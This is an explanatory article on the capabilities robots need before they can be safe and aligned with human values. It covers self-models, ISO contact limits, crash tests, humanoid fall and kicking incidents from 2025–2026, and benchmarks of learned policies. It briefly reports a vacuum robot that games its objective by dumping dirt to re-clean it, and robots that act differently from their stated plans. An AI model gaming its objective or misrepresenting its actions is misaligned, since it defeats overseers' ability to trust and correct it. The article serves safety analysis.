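# What robots must be capable of before they can be safe and serve human values

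## What a robot must be capable of before it can serve people safely

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes what to do next and acts on the world with a body. For most of the history of industrial robotics, factories kept people safe largely by fencing them off from the robots, which worked on parts that arrived in the same place every time. Developers now want robots that work among people, in kitchens, hospital corridors and streets. The most ambitious are generalist robots, which take an instruction in ordinary language and attempt whatever task it describes, so nobody can list in advance what they will encounter.

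According to one line of thought, a robot's safety and its value alignment (acting in accordance with the values of the people it affects) both depend on a handful of capabilities. The robot has to interact robustly with the physical world, which means staying effective and harmless when contact, objects or people differ from what it expected. It needs common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, causes, people and social rules that instructions leave out. It has to monitor its own body, performance and competence while it works. It also has to communicate its own state and understand what people intend. On this view, a robot that lacks these capabilities remains unsafe however well its makers chose its goals.

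### Where the demand comes from

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, sets out a particularly full list of requirements in *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development of behaviour* (2019). The paper starts from the core claim of "human-centred" robotics, that robots must work for the benefit of humans and cause neither harm nor uneasiness. According to the paper, this requires a robot to handle open-ended situations and tasks, and to achieve its effects reliably, safely, in line with human values and in a way that people accept. The robot must also communicate about its own behaviour and reasoning, and about people's intentions, values and feelings. Finally, it must do all of this in circumstances that nobody programmed or trained it for. This last requirement is the hard one, since a robot can appear to meet all the others in a demonstration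 where the team chose the setting and the objects.

Of the five headings above, physical robustness, communication and the grasp of intentions are close to Kuniyoshi's own wording. Common sense and self-monitoring are inferred from his last clause, because a machine outside its training can only rely on general knowledge of the world and some sign that the situation is unfamiliar. He states his demands as requirements but offers no proof that each is necessary. He focuses on the remedy, a single system that develops from bodily experience somewhat as an infant does. In *From Embodiment To Super-Embodiment*, Kuniyoshi (2025) still calls embodiment crucial for making AI reliable and aligned.

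Lecture slides published by Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2024), similarly list lack of common sense and the understanding of intention and meaning among the problems of present AI. The slides also include Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and next to it the question of what "harm" is. A machine cannot follow a rule against harm if it has no way of telling which events count as harm.

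The worry about goals is older than the worry about capabilities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces it to Norbert Wiener in 1960. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind he describes a failure of value alignment as people giving machines, perhaps inadvertently, objectives that match their own imperfectly. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, turned the worry into a research programme, which grew out of a 2015 conference and went with an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Kuniyoshi cites it as a neighbour of his own position. It divides the ways in which a system can disappoint its makers into four areas:

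- verification ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity ("Did I build the right system?");
- security against manipulation by unauthorised parties;
- control, meaning whether people can still fix a system that is already running.

The distinction between verification and validity is important for robots. A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the theorem is true, the robot can still do damage. The assumptions φ may be false where the robot works, for example if the proof assumed a dry floor and somebody spilled water. Or the requirements ψ may be wrong. Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps out its dirt container and cleans up the same dirt again. The requirement should have specified a clean floor. No proof can catch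 this kind of mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check ψ against.

A robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part, so the assumptions made about them may be false. One suggestion is that it may be more practical to verify that the robot acts correctly given the knowledge it has. This is sensible, but the robot's safety then depends on what it knows, so we still have to ask what capabilities it needs.

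In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published the 23 Asilomar principles. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) reprints several. Principle 6 asks that an AI system stay safe and secure for as long as it is in use, and that people be able to verify this "where applicable and feasible". Under Principle 10, designers should assure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems align with human values. Neither principle specifies what a machine would have to be able to do. In a talk that was also given in January 2017, Russell (2017) noted that "subintelligent systems in human environments" need value alignment too, so the problem arises before superhuman AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan Interview* (2017), from the same month, the Berkeley roboticist observed that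 engineers already write down one constraint when they have something more general in mind. She suggested building safety in from the start rather than adding it to a capable system later.

The roboticist Alan Winfield, of the University of the West of England, sketched an argument for self-aware robots in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013) and developed it in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014). He argues that safe and ethical autonomous robots may "not be achievable at all" unless engineers build some form of self-awareness into them. He uses "self-awareness" to mean only that the robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Before acting, the robot simulates each possible next action, rules out those that end badly and lets its ordinary controller choose among the rest. Winfield thinks robots need this ability because safety engineering normally requires people to analyse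 all possible hazards beforehand, which they cannot do in an unpredictable place. The robot therefore has to model the hazards as it meets them.

In one of Winfield's worked cases, a robot and a woman are both near a deep hole, and she is walking towards it. The robot can go left, go straight on, go right or stand still. Winfield scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot goes left or stands still, the score is 0 for the robot and 10 for the woman. If it goes straight on, both fall in. If it goes right, it bumps into her at low speed, which scores 4 for each of them and stops her from falling. A short rule then selects the action with the least bad outcome for the human. This ethical rule takes only a few lines, and nearly everything else in the design is for tracking where things are and predicting what will happen to them.

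The case that self-simulation helps make robots safe is stronger than the case that safety is "not achievable at all" without it. A downward-facing sensor stops a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of the stairs without any model, so self-simulation is useful only for hazards that nobody fitted a sensor or wrote a rule for. Winfield also argues that self-simulation cannot make a robot less safe, since it only removes options from a controller that would have run anyway. But if the simulation wrongly removes the only safe action, the controller has to choose among worse ones. He acknowledges that misperception gives the simulation a false starting point, that a simulation of one complex humanoid ran at about a quarter of real-time speed, and that fully validating such a robot might not be possible. A later article, *Artificial consciousness*, identifies the need to build a model of the robot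 as the approach's weakness.

Chatila, Renaudo and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Self-Aware Robots*, widened the idea. They call present robots "zombies" that repeat actions without understanding them, and name two abilities that robots need to do better. With self-evaluation, a robot represents which skills it has learned and in which situations they apply, and goes back to slower planning where they do not. With meta-reasoning, it deliberates on its own goals and how it reaches them. In their example, a robot and a person have to take books off a table, sweep it and put the books back. The robot keeps track of what the person knows. If she was out of the room when it swept, it can work out that she is standing idle because she doesn't know the sweeping is done, and tell her. If she was there, it can keep quiet. But the group supplied the models of the world, the task and the person by hand,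 and had validated only parts of the architecture.

By 2017, researchers working on goals and those working on bodies were at least attending the same meetings. *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (Krakovna, 2017) reports that a panel with Kuniyoshi named embodied cognition as one of the immediate research problems, and that other speakers at the event discussed value alignment. This history consists of proposals and some small demonstrations, so the argument for necessity has to rest on its own reasoning.

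### A robot, a table and a cup of tea

The following example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate that reasoning. A home robot on wheels weighs 40 kg and has two arms. A woman leaving the house tells it, "Clear the table and bring my mother her tea." Her mother, who is in her eighties, is sitting in an armchair in the next room. On the table are two plates, a glass, a newspaper with a half-finished crossword, a pill box and two mugs, one of them full and hot.

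Such a machine's sensors include cameras, gauges in the joints that measure the position of the arms, and perhaps touch or force sensors in the grippers. The policy, the part of the software that determines what the robot does next, takes in their signals together with the instruction. In many recent robots the policy is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often start with a network already trained on text and images from the internet, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. A low-level controller converts the policy's output, such as "move the gripper there", into motor commands many times a second and keeps the movement within what the joints can do.

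Some designs divide the work further, with a planner that produces steps in words, such as "pick up the full mug", and a controller that carries them out. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) see advantages in this design because people can read the plan and add constraints to it. They also warn that a mismatch between planner and controller can produce dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone. A vision-language-action model replaces the hand-designed interface between the two with a representation learned in training. It is not yet known whether that representation is reliable in new situations.

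Several features of current practice make it harder for a robot to serve tea safely. Data collectors mostly record experts succeeding, so a network may have learned from many examples of mugs arriving upright and very few of mugs tipping over. Much of a language model's safety comes from a later stage of training, which is far less developed in robotics. Many of the models that control robots are too large to run on the robot itself, which then depends on a connection to a distant computer. Better reasoning also can't make up for a missing sensor. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect spoiled milk before serving it.

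### Physical safety, semantic safety and values

In robotics, safety has traditionally meant physical safety, which is keeping the robot and its surroundings out of harmful physical states such as collisions, falls and excessive force. Let x(t) be the physical state of the robot and its environment at time t, and F the set of states that engineers have marked as unsafe. The robot is physically safe if x(t) never enters F. This definition assumes that someone can specify F, and it has supported decades of work on controllers and planners with strong assurances for cars, drones, spacecraft and other systems.

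Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and what they mean. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of serving peanuts to someone with an allergy, handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and leaving a blanket on a space heater. A robot cannot detect these hazards from geometry. A plate of biscuits at the mother's elbow has the same shape and position whether or not nuts are dangerous to her. Nobody knows how to define a state space that includes such facts along with the physical ones, and nobody can list all the constraints, so F cannot be specified in the form the mathematics needs.

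There is no sharp line between the two. Sinha and colleagues place hazards on a spectrum according to how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. Recognising the danger of a gripper closing on a finger takes little context, and the harm is immediate. The blanket takes more context to judge, and the burn comes later. Hot tea lies in between, because predicting the splash takes only physics, but judging whether the mother can hold a full mug steady requires knowing something about her.

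Value alignment is broader than either. Sinha and colleagues describe it as whether the people concerned think a robot should do something, as opposed to whether it could. Throwing away the half-finished crossword would be wrong even though it would injure nobody. Misalignment can arise in the plan itself or in the movements that carry out a good plan, as when a robot fetches a bag of crisps but crushes them in its grip. The robot may also act differently from its stated plan, so supervising it by reading its plans is much less reliable than it sounds.

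### The dependency argument

The reasons for the listed capabilities form a chain. Suppose the robot is to honour some value in its current situation, such as the mother's health and comfort.

1. It must recognise what in the situation bears on that value. The pill box and the heat of the tea matter, and the pattern on the mug does not. This calls for common sense, and for sensors that register the relevant thing at all.
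2. It must foresee what its action will do. A full mug on a moving base behaves differently from a full mug on a shelf. This calls for common sense about causes and for a self-model, an internal representation of the robot's own body and abilities from which it can predict the effects of its actions. It also calls for robust interaction, because predictions about contact are often wrong and the robot has to stay harmless when they are.
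3. It must know whether it can carry the action out. Predicting what a firm grip on a wet handle would achieve is no use to a robot that cannot manage the grip. This calls for self-monitoring, and in particular for calibration, the agreement between how confident a system is and how often it is right.
4. It must know what the person wants. "Her tea" may be the full mug on the table or a fresh one, and "clear" may or may not include the crossword. This calls for intention inference, estimating from words, movements and context what somebody wants or is about to do.
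5. It must let the person correct it, since any of the earlier steps can go wrong. This calls for communication of its own state, including legibility: how early and how surely an observer can tell the robot's goal from its movement.

Here, a robot "knows" or "recognises" something if it holds the information in a form that changes what it does, whether or not it has any inner experience.

The order matters somewhat, because an error in step 1 tends to go unnoticed. A robot that never registered the pill box as important can still predict exactly where the box will land in the cupboard, be rightly confident of putting it there, and see no reason to ask.

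The chain also has a hidden premise, often false, that the robot must take each step itself. A designer can supply a mug with a lid, the daughter can let the tea cool and put the pill box away before she leaves, and the household can agree that the robot never enters the room with the armchair. Each measure shrinks the operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which people have approved the robot, and makes some capability less necessary. So the argument supports the claim that the more open the domain, the fewer steps people can take for the robot, but not that every robot needs every capability. Kuniyoshi's demand about circumstances beyond programming and training describes the extreme case, where nobody else can take any of the steps.

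Within an open domain, some steps are better supported than others. Step 1 seems the strongest, since it is hard to see how a robot could respect a consideration that has no effect on it, except by luck. Step 3 is nearly as strong for a machine that can spill hot liquid on someone. Step 2 is weaker in the version that requires a self-model, because a reflex can sometimes replace foresight, as with the vacuum cleaner at the stairs.

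Step 4 is probably the weakest as a condition for safety. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, concedes that a robot may not need theory of mind, the ability to predict and explain what others do, in order to behave ethically, though he expects that predicting intentions would extend the range of situations in which it can. The robot can keep the tea off the mother's lap without any idea whether she wanted tea. It can also ask her, which replaces a good deal of inference with one question, at some cost in patience if it asks about every plate. As a condition for value alignment the step holds up better, because bringing people things they do not want fails them even when nobody gets hurt. (Whether a robot that reads wishes accurately will then act for the person's good is a separate doubt, since the same skill would serve someone who wanted to exploit her.)

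Step 5 has a different weakness. If steps 1 to 4 always succeeded, nobody would need to correct the robot, so correction is a safeguard for when one of them fails. Given what Russell and colleagues say about requirements that no one can verify, a household should insist on it. But correction depends less on communication than the list suggests. A stop button needs no explanation from the robot, and it may well be the most dependable device on the machine. To press it in time, though, the mother has to realise from an armchair, before the mug tips, that something is about to go wrong, and for that she needs some sign of what the robot is about to do.

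## Keeping physical contact harmless when things do not go as planned

A stop button protects the mother only if somebody presses it in time. If nobody does, engineers have four other protections, which they usually consider in this order. The robot can keep its distance, move slowly when it has to come close, limit the force of any contact, and give way once it has touched someone. All four work with distances, speeds and forces, so they can still protect her when the policy has misunderstood its task.

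### Distance and speed

A robot that uses speed-and-separation monitoring keeps measuring the distance to the nearest person, and slows down or stops before the gap gets too small. ISO/TS 15066, a specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robots sharing a workspace with people, contains a formula for the gap. ISO has since taken the material into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for industrial robot applications. With constant speeds up to the moment of braking, the formula comes to

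S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

S is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact. The person approaches at speed v_h and the robot at speed v_r. T_r is the time the robot needs to detect the person and begin braking, T_s is the time it then needs to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the robot doesn't measure the person's speed, the specification sets v_h to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

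Suppose the tea robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. Let C be 0.2 m and Z 0.1 m. The gap must then be 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 m, and more than half of that comes from the person's walking. At 0.25 m/s, with equally hard braking, about 0.61 m is enough. Slowing down shortens the braking distance and also gives the person less time to walk into the robot. But some gap is needed at any speed, and the robot has to come closer than that to hand somebody a mug.

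Braking hard can also spill a drink the robot is carrying, which the formula doesn't account for. A stop from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds is a deceleration of about a third of gravity, which tilts the surface of a liquid by nearly 19 degrees. In a mug 8 cm wide, the tea climbs almost 1.4 cm up the leading side, even before any sloshing. A robot that stops in time to avoid hitting the person in the armchair may therefore still throw hot tea at them. For this job, it would be better to drive slowly enough that the robot never has to brake hard, or to use a mug with a lid.

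### How hard the arm may hit

Where the robot has to come within reach, designers can use power and force limiting, which permits contact but keeps it below a set force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the moving part of the robot, the other is the part of the body it hits, and the spring is the give in the flesh and bone. Let v be their relative speed, k the stiffness of the spring, m_r and m_h the two masses, and μ their reduced mass:

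μ = (m_r × m_h) / (m_r + m_h)

At the moment of greatest compression the two masses are moving together, and the spring has absorbed all the energy of their relative motion. So ½μv² = ½kx², where x is the compression. The peak force is kx, which gives

F = v × √(k × μ)

For the chest, the specification gives an effective mass of 40 kg, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a limit of 140 N for lasting contact. The limit doubles to 280 N for transient contact, a brief blow from which the body can recoil. The robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it carries. If the tea robot's arm has 9 kg of moving parts and holds a half-kilogram mug, its effective mass is 5 kg. The reduced mass is then 4.44 kg, the square root of reduced mass times stiffness is 333 N per m/s, and the fastest permissible speed is 280 / 333, or about 0.84 m/s. At that speed, the blow transfers about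 1.6 joules to the chest.

The result depends heavily on what hits what:

| Contact | Reduced mass | Stiffness | Transient limit | Permissible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm (5 kg) against chest | 4.44 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.84 m/s |
| Arm with doubled effective mass (10 kg) against chest | 8 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Whole robot (40 kg) rolling into chest | 20 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.40 m/s |
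| Arm (5 kg) against hand | 0.54 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.40 m/s |

A builder should be careful with the 0.84 m/s figure. If the back of the armchair stops the mother from recoiling, the contact lasts and the 140 N limit applies. The spring formula then no longer holds, because the motors keep pushing after the first blow, so the robot must also cap its steady force. Pressure has separate limits. The limit for the breastbone is 120 N/cm², doubled to 240 N/cm² for a brief blow. A hard corner of one square centimetre that strikes with 280 N exceeds it, which is why designers round and pad their robots.

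The head is a bigger problem because the specification does not allow even a brief blow to the skull or face. In a factory, where people mostly stand, an arm at table height passes well below the head. The mother is sitting, so her face is about level with a gripper bringing her a mug. The robot therefore has to plan a path that keeps its arm away from her head, since slowing down isn't enough to make contact there acceptable.

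The pressure limits come from a study in which 100 healthy adults reported when a pressure began to hurt. A woman in her eighties may bruise or break a rib at a force that a younger adult would only find unpleasant. The specification covers workplaces and gives no safety margin for someone like her, so a designer who uses these limits for a home robot has to choose one.

### Giving way on contact

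An ordinary industrial arm controls its position. If something blocks it, it pushes harder until it arrives or reaches its torque limit. With impedance control, which the engineer Neville Hogan set out in 1985, the arm behaves as though a spring and a damper connected its gripper to a moving target:

M × (a − a₀) + D × (v − v₀) + K × (x − x₀) = F

Here x, v and a are the position, velocity and acceleration of the gripper, and x₀, v₀ and a₀ are those of the target. F is the external force on the gripper. The designer chooses the apparent mass M, the damping D and the stiffness K, and the controller computes the motor torques that make the arm respond as if it had those properties.

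If the mother's shoulder holds the gripper 10 cm short of its target and the stiffness K is 500 N/m, the arm presses on her with 50 N. At 5,000 N/m, it presses with 500 N, far over the limit. But a soft arm is less accurate. With K at 500 N/m, a mug that weighs half a kilogram more than the robot assumed makes the gripper sag by about 1 cm. Developers therefore tend to vary the stiffness with the task, or make the arm soft in some directions and stiff in others. They also have to cap the distance between gripper and target. Otherwise, a policy with a wrong estimate of the scene can keep moving the target further into the obstacle, which increases the force even when the arm is soft.

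The robot also needs to notice that it has hit something. It can do this without any touch-sensitive skin, by comparing the torques in its joints with those that its motion should require. In a widely used method, which Alessandro De Luca and colleagues tested on a lightweight arm in 2006, the controller calculates the arm's momentum from the joint speeds. It also predicts how that momentum should change, given the motor torques and gravity. Any difference must come from an outside force. The resulting signal r follows the external torque τ_ext with a short delay:

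dr/dt = G × (τ_ext − r)

A larger gain G shortens the delay but lets in more noise. When r passes a threshold, the controller can stop the arm, let it go limp or move it back the way it came. If the threshold is too low, the robot stops every time friction or an unexpectedly full mug makes the prediction wrong, and if it is too high, the robot misses light contacts. The threshold is harder to set in a home than in a factory because a home robot touches things on purpose all day and has to distinguish intended contact, such as leaning on a table, from accidental contact, such as hitting a person's arm.

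A robot has very little time to react to a collision. In the spring model, the force peaks after (π/2) × √(μ/k), which is about 21 milliseconds for the 5 kg arm against the chest. The forehead is six times as stiff and the head much lighter, so the peak there comes after about 6 milliseconds. A policy that issues ten commands a second is too slow to react before either peak. The reflex therefore has to run in the low-level controller, and even there it does more to prevent prolonged pushing than to soften the first blow. The first blow depends on speed and mass, which the designer has to set beforehand.

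### What crash tests found

Sami Haddadin, Alin Albu-Schäffer and Gerd Hirzinger, then at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, used car-safety tests to assess how much harm such blows do. At a crash-test facility of the German automobile club ADAC, they had a 14 kg lightweight arm strike a standard crash-test dummy at speeds of up to 2 m/s. They later compared it with heavier industrial robots, including one weighing more than two tonnes. They measured the acceleration of the dummy's head and converted it into the Head Injury Criterion, a score that car testers use to estimate the risk of serious brain injury.

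At 2 m/s the lightweight arm produced a score of about 25, and European car testers treat values below 650 as low risk. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009) presents the team's more surprising result, that the robot's mass soon stops mattering if the head is free to move. The two-mass model explains why. As m_r grows, the reduced mass approaches but never exceeds the mass of the head, about 4.4 kg. At around 2 m/s even the heaviest robot stayed below the threshold for serious injury.

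This reassurance doesn't extend to facial fractures, which the Head Injury Criterion doesn't measure and which need much less force (the team worked with a figure of about 660 N for the upper jaw). It also doesn't apply when a wall or a chair back holds the head in place, because a heavy robot can then crush the head at low speed. The tests used blunt impactors, but the same laboratory later drove kitchen knives, scissors and a screwdriver into silicone and pig tissue, and found that quick collision detection could greatly reduce the depth of the wound. In a home, the limit on the arm's force should therefore depend on what the robot is holding, which means the robot has to recognise the object first.

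### When stopping makes a robot fall

Everything so far assumes that a robot is safe once it stops. If the tea robot loses power, its brakes lock and it stands on its wheels. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Machine safety engineers distinguish several kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then cuts it. According to The Robot Report, an earlier version of Digit, a two-legged humanoid warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, had a category 1 stop. This gives the robot time to reach a stable posture before it loses power. A category 1 stop doesn't help when the fault is in the battery, a motor or the balance software itself.

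The company's newest model, Digit 5, is 180 cm tall and weighs 128.8 kg, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). As a rough estimate, if it tips over about its feet like a uniform rod, its centre of mass drops 0.9 m and the fall releases 128.8 × 9.81 × 0.9, or about 1,100 joules. The permissible blow to the chest in the worked example carried 1.6 joules. A person in the way wouldn't absorb all of the fall's energy, but even one per cent of it would be several times the limit. The top of the rod would reach the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.8), or about 7.3 m/s. A fall that begins from a lean of five degrees takes about 1.3 seconds. An alert warehouse worker could step away in that time, but somebody in an armchair could not.

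Low weight makes a falling humanoid much less dangerous, but the fall still releases far more energy than the limits that ISO set for arms allow. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports that the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, weighs about 32 kg. If its centre of mass starts at about 0.65 m, a fall releases some 200 joules, more than a hundred times the energy of the permissible blow.

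A robot can still hurt people after it falls. In February 2026, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, thrashed its limbs on the ground and made a man's nose bleed, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). A post on X, reproduced by ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, attributed the thrashing to training that had taught the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. This explanation seems to be unconfirmed, but it is plausible. If training rewards a robot for getting up and the simulation never includes a bystander, nothing in the training teaches it to keep its legs still. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a similar episode at a school sports day, where a robot tripped and kept throwing kung-fu kicks while the performers backed away. Both robots needed a rule for what to do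 after a fall, such as going limp unless the space around them is clear.

### The robot that kicked a child

In the best-known incident of 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial-arts moves at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the stomach on 1 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that there were no clear barriers. It also reports that the boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt, and that nobody has established exactly what caused the kick.

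According to 自由時報's *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report that draws on Chinese media, the park's manager was controlling the robot at the time. If so, a person chose when the robot kicked, and the robot had no working means of rejecting the command. Many people who shared the video treated it as a machine turning on a human, but on this account the incident is poor evidence about the judgement of autonomous robots.

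The park show is better evidence about physical safety. If the robot's foot and lower leg have an effective mass of 3 kg, any kick faster than about 1.3 m/s exceeds the ISO transient force limit of 220 N for an adult abdomen (assuming an effective body mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 10 N/mm). A convincing roundhouse kick has to be much faster than that, so no setting of the arm or leg could have made the show safe at close range. People had to be kept at a distance, but the park had no cordon and the robot apparently didn't check for people before it moved.

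A worse accident had happened in November 2025, but it became widely known only in August 2026. A remote-controlled robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, stepped forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that she lost four teeth and needed three stitches, and that a museum official said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. The company that ran the show confirmed to 中国新闻周刊 that the robot was a Unitree (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The same article describes a humanoid about 1.6 m tall, also with no physical barrier around it, that left its planned path at a shopping centre in Chengdu in February 2026 and knocked over an elderly spectator.

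These press reports cover only a handful of incidents, and nobody has published how many shows passed without one, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate. They do show a common pattern, in which the person with the remote control had to judge the distance while also running the performance. Separation monitoring would have taken over judging the distance. A builder should therefore make sure that it also works during remote control, when people may assume that the operator is watching.

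### A humanoid that kneels

Agility's Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, instead uses sensors and AI algorithms to detect people, and then stops, moves away or sits down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. Digit 5 also gives visual and audible signals before it moves. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes the company's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

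Kneeling is a sensible way to stop. A kneeling robot has less far to fall and, with more of its body on the ground, is less likely to tip, so it can lose power with less danger. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass from 0.9 m to 0.5 m, the energy available for a fall drops from about 1,100 to about 630 joules. This is still a lot, so most of the benefit has to come from the steadier posture. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, contrasts this graded response with a plain switch-off, after which somebody has to restart the robot.

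This approach depends on detecting people early, because the time taken to kneel replaces the braking time T_s in the separation formula. If kneeling took 1.5 seconds and the robot needed 0.1 seconds to react, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 2.56 m before the robot was down. With the same allowances for reach and error as before, the robot would have to detect people almost 3 m away. Someone coming round a corner may already be closer than that. It may then be safer for the robot to stand still than to start kneeling next to them, which is presumably one reason for giving it several responses to choose from.

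So far almost all the evidence comes from the company. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for its fleet, but those hours are weak evidence here because the earlier robots worked behind barriers. TecnoAndroid reports that early customers should get Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, and that Velagapudi would describe the sensors only as a few different types of vision-based sensor. The design also depends on detecting people reliably, including someone who is crouching, half hidden by a shelf or carrying a large box. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. A buyer therefore has a good reason to prefer wheels unless the job involves stairs or something else that only legs can manage.

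Research on the subject is growing unevenly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with recent work on collision avoidance, compliant mechanisms and control that can handle faults and falls. Standards lag behind the technology, and ISO is still drafting one for robots that must balance.

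### Learned policies outside their training conditions

The protections above limit how hard a robot touches people, but they don't make it good at its task. Most generalist robots rely on a learned policy for that, and the policy is robust if it still works when the scene differs from those in its training data. Two groups of researchers showed in October 2025 that success rates on standard tests are a poor measure of this robustness.

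Both started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or an object in a drawer. Developers typically train a vision-language-action model on demonstrations of these tasks and then test it in nearly the same scenes, where the best models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus*, by Senyu Fei, Siyin Wang and colleagues, changed one aspect of the scene at a time: the layout of the objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the noise in the sensors. Modest changes reduced performance from 95% to below 30% in the worst cases. The models were most sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position.

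A robot in a home has to cope with ordinary changes, such as a cleaner wiping its camera and leaving it pointing slightly lower, or the robot parking a little further from the table than usual. An engineer could test for both in an afternoon, and should do so before testing anything more unusual.

Changes of wording, on the other hand, made little difference. Further tests suggested that the models mostly ignored the instruction rather than understanding the new wording. A model can do this and still succeed when the scene alone is enough to predict the task, for example if every training scene with a bowl and a plate ended with the bowl on the plate. The tea robot could have learned to carry mugs to the kitchen in this way, and would then do so whatever the daughter asked for. If instructions have little effect on what a policy does, a spoken "stop" that reaches the robot only through the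 policy may not work either, so the command needs its own route to the motors.

Xueyang Zhou, Yangming Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *LIBERO-PRO*. They changed the objects, their starting positions, the instructions and the surroundings, and found that models that scored above 90% on the standard test could fall to 0%. Some models kept making the grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and produced the same actions when the instruction was gibberish. The researchers attribute this to the models memorising sequences of actions together with the layouts in which those actions worked.

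We don't know how far these results carry over to real robots. The tests took place in simulation, and the models had their final training on a narrow set of scenes, which encourages memorisation. A policy trained in many different homes should do better, and Fei and colleagues recovered much of the loss by training a model on deliberately varied scenes. But varied training helps with the kinds of change its designers included, and a robot in an open domain will also meet others. These tests are a good reason to distrust a high score from a familiar scene, but they don't show that vision-language-action models are bound to be brittle.

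Another limitation, more important for safety, is that the benchmarks count only whether the robot completed the task. A robot that freezes in front of an unfamiliar table fails the test but hurts nobody, while one that sweeps a glass onto the floor on its way to the right mug may pass. Anyone evaluating a home robot should make the same changes to camera, lighting, objects and wording, and also record the peak contact force, how many things the robot knocked over and how often it came too close to a person. The rise in harm could be quite different from the drop in success.

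Better training data would help with both, but recordings of spills and collisions are hard to obtain. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers may have to put people and robots in danger to make them, and the safety of doing so is largely unexplored. Developers can avoid some of the danger by using dummies, simulated people and cold tea, provided that the robot's sensors respond to them as they would to real people and hot tea.

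### Long household tasks

Most of these benchmark tasks last well under a minute, whereas clearing a table and delivering tea takes many steps. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5, a vision-language-action model, could control wheeled robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The company also listed recurring failures: the robot could not open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm blocked its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe up, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly. In November 2025, the company described a successor, π*0.6, which also learned from its own attempts. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs show impressive endurance, but each repeated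 one kind of task, and the company chose which runs to report.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge allowed a more neutral comparison. The organisers set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation and supplied 10,000 demonstrations by human operators. The winning entry, by Ilia Larchenko, Gleb Zarin and Akash Karnatak, built on π0.5 and scored 26% on a measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer models have probably improved on this, but the score shows how far a strong policy of late 2025 was from doing housework reliably when its developers couldn't choose the tasks.

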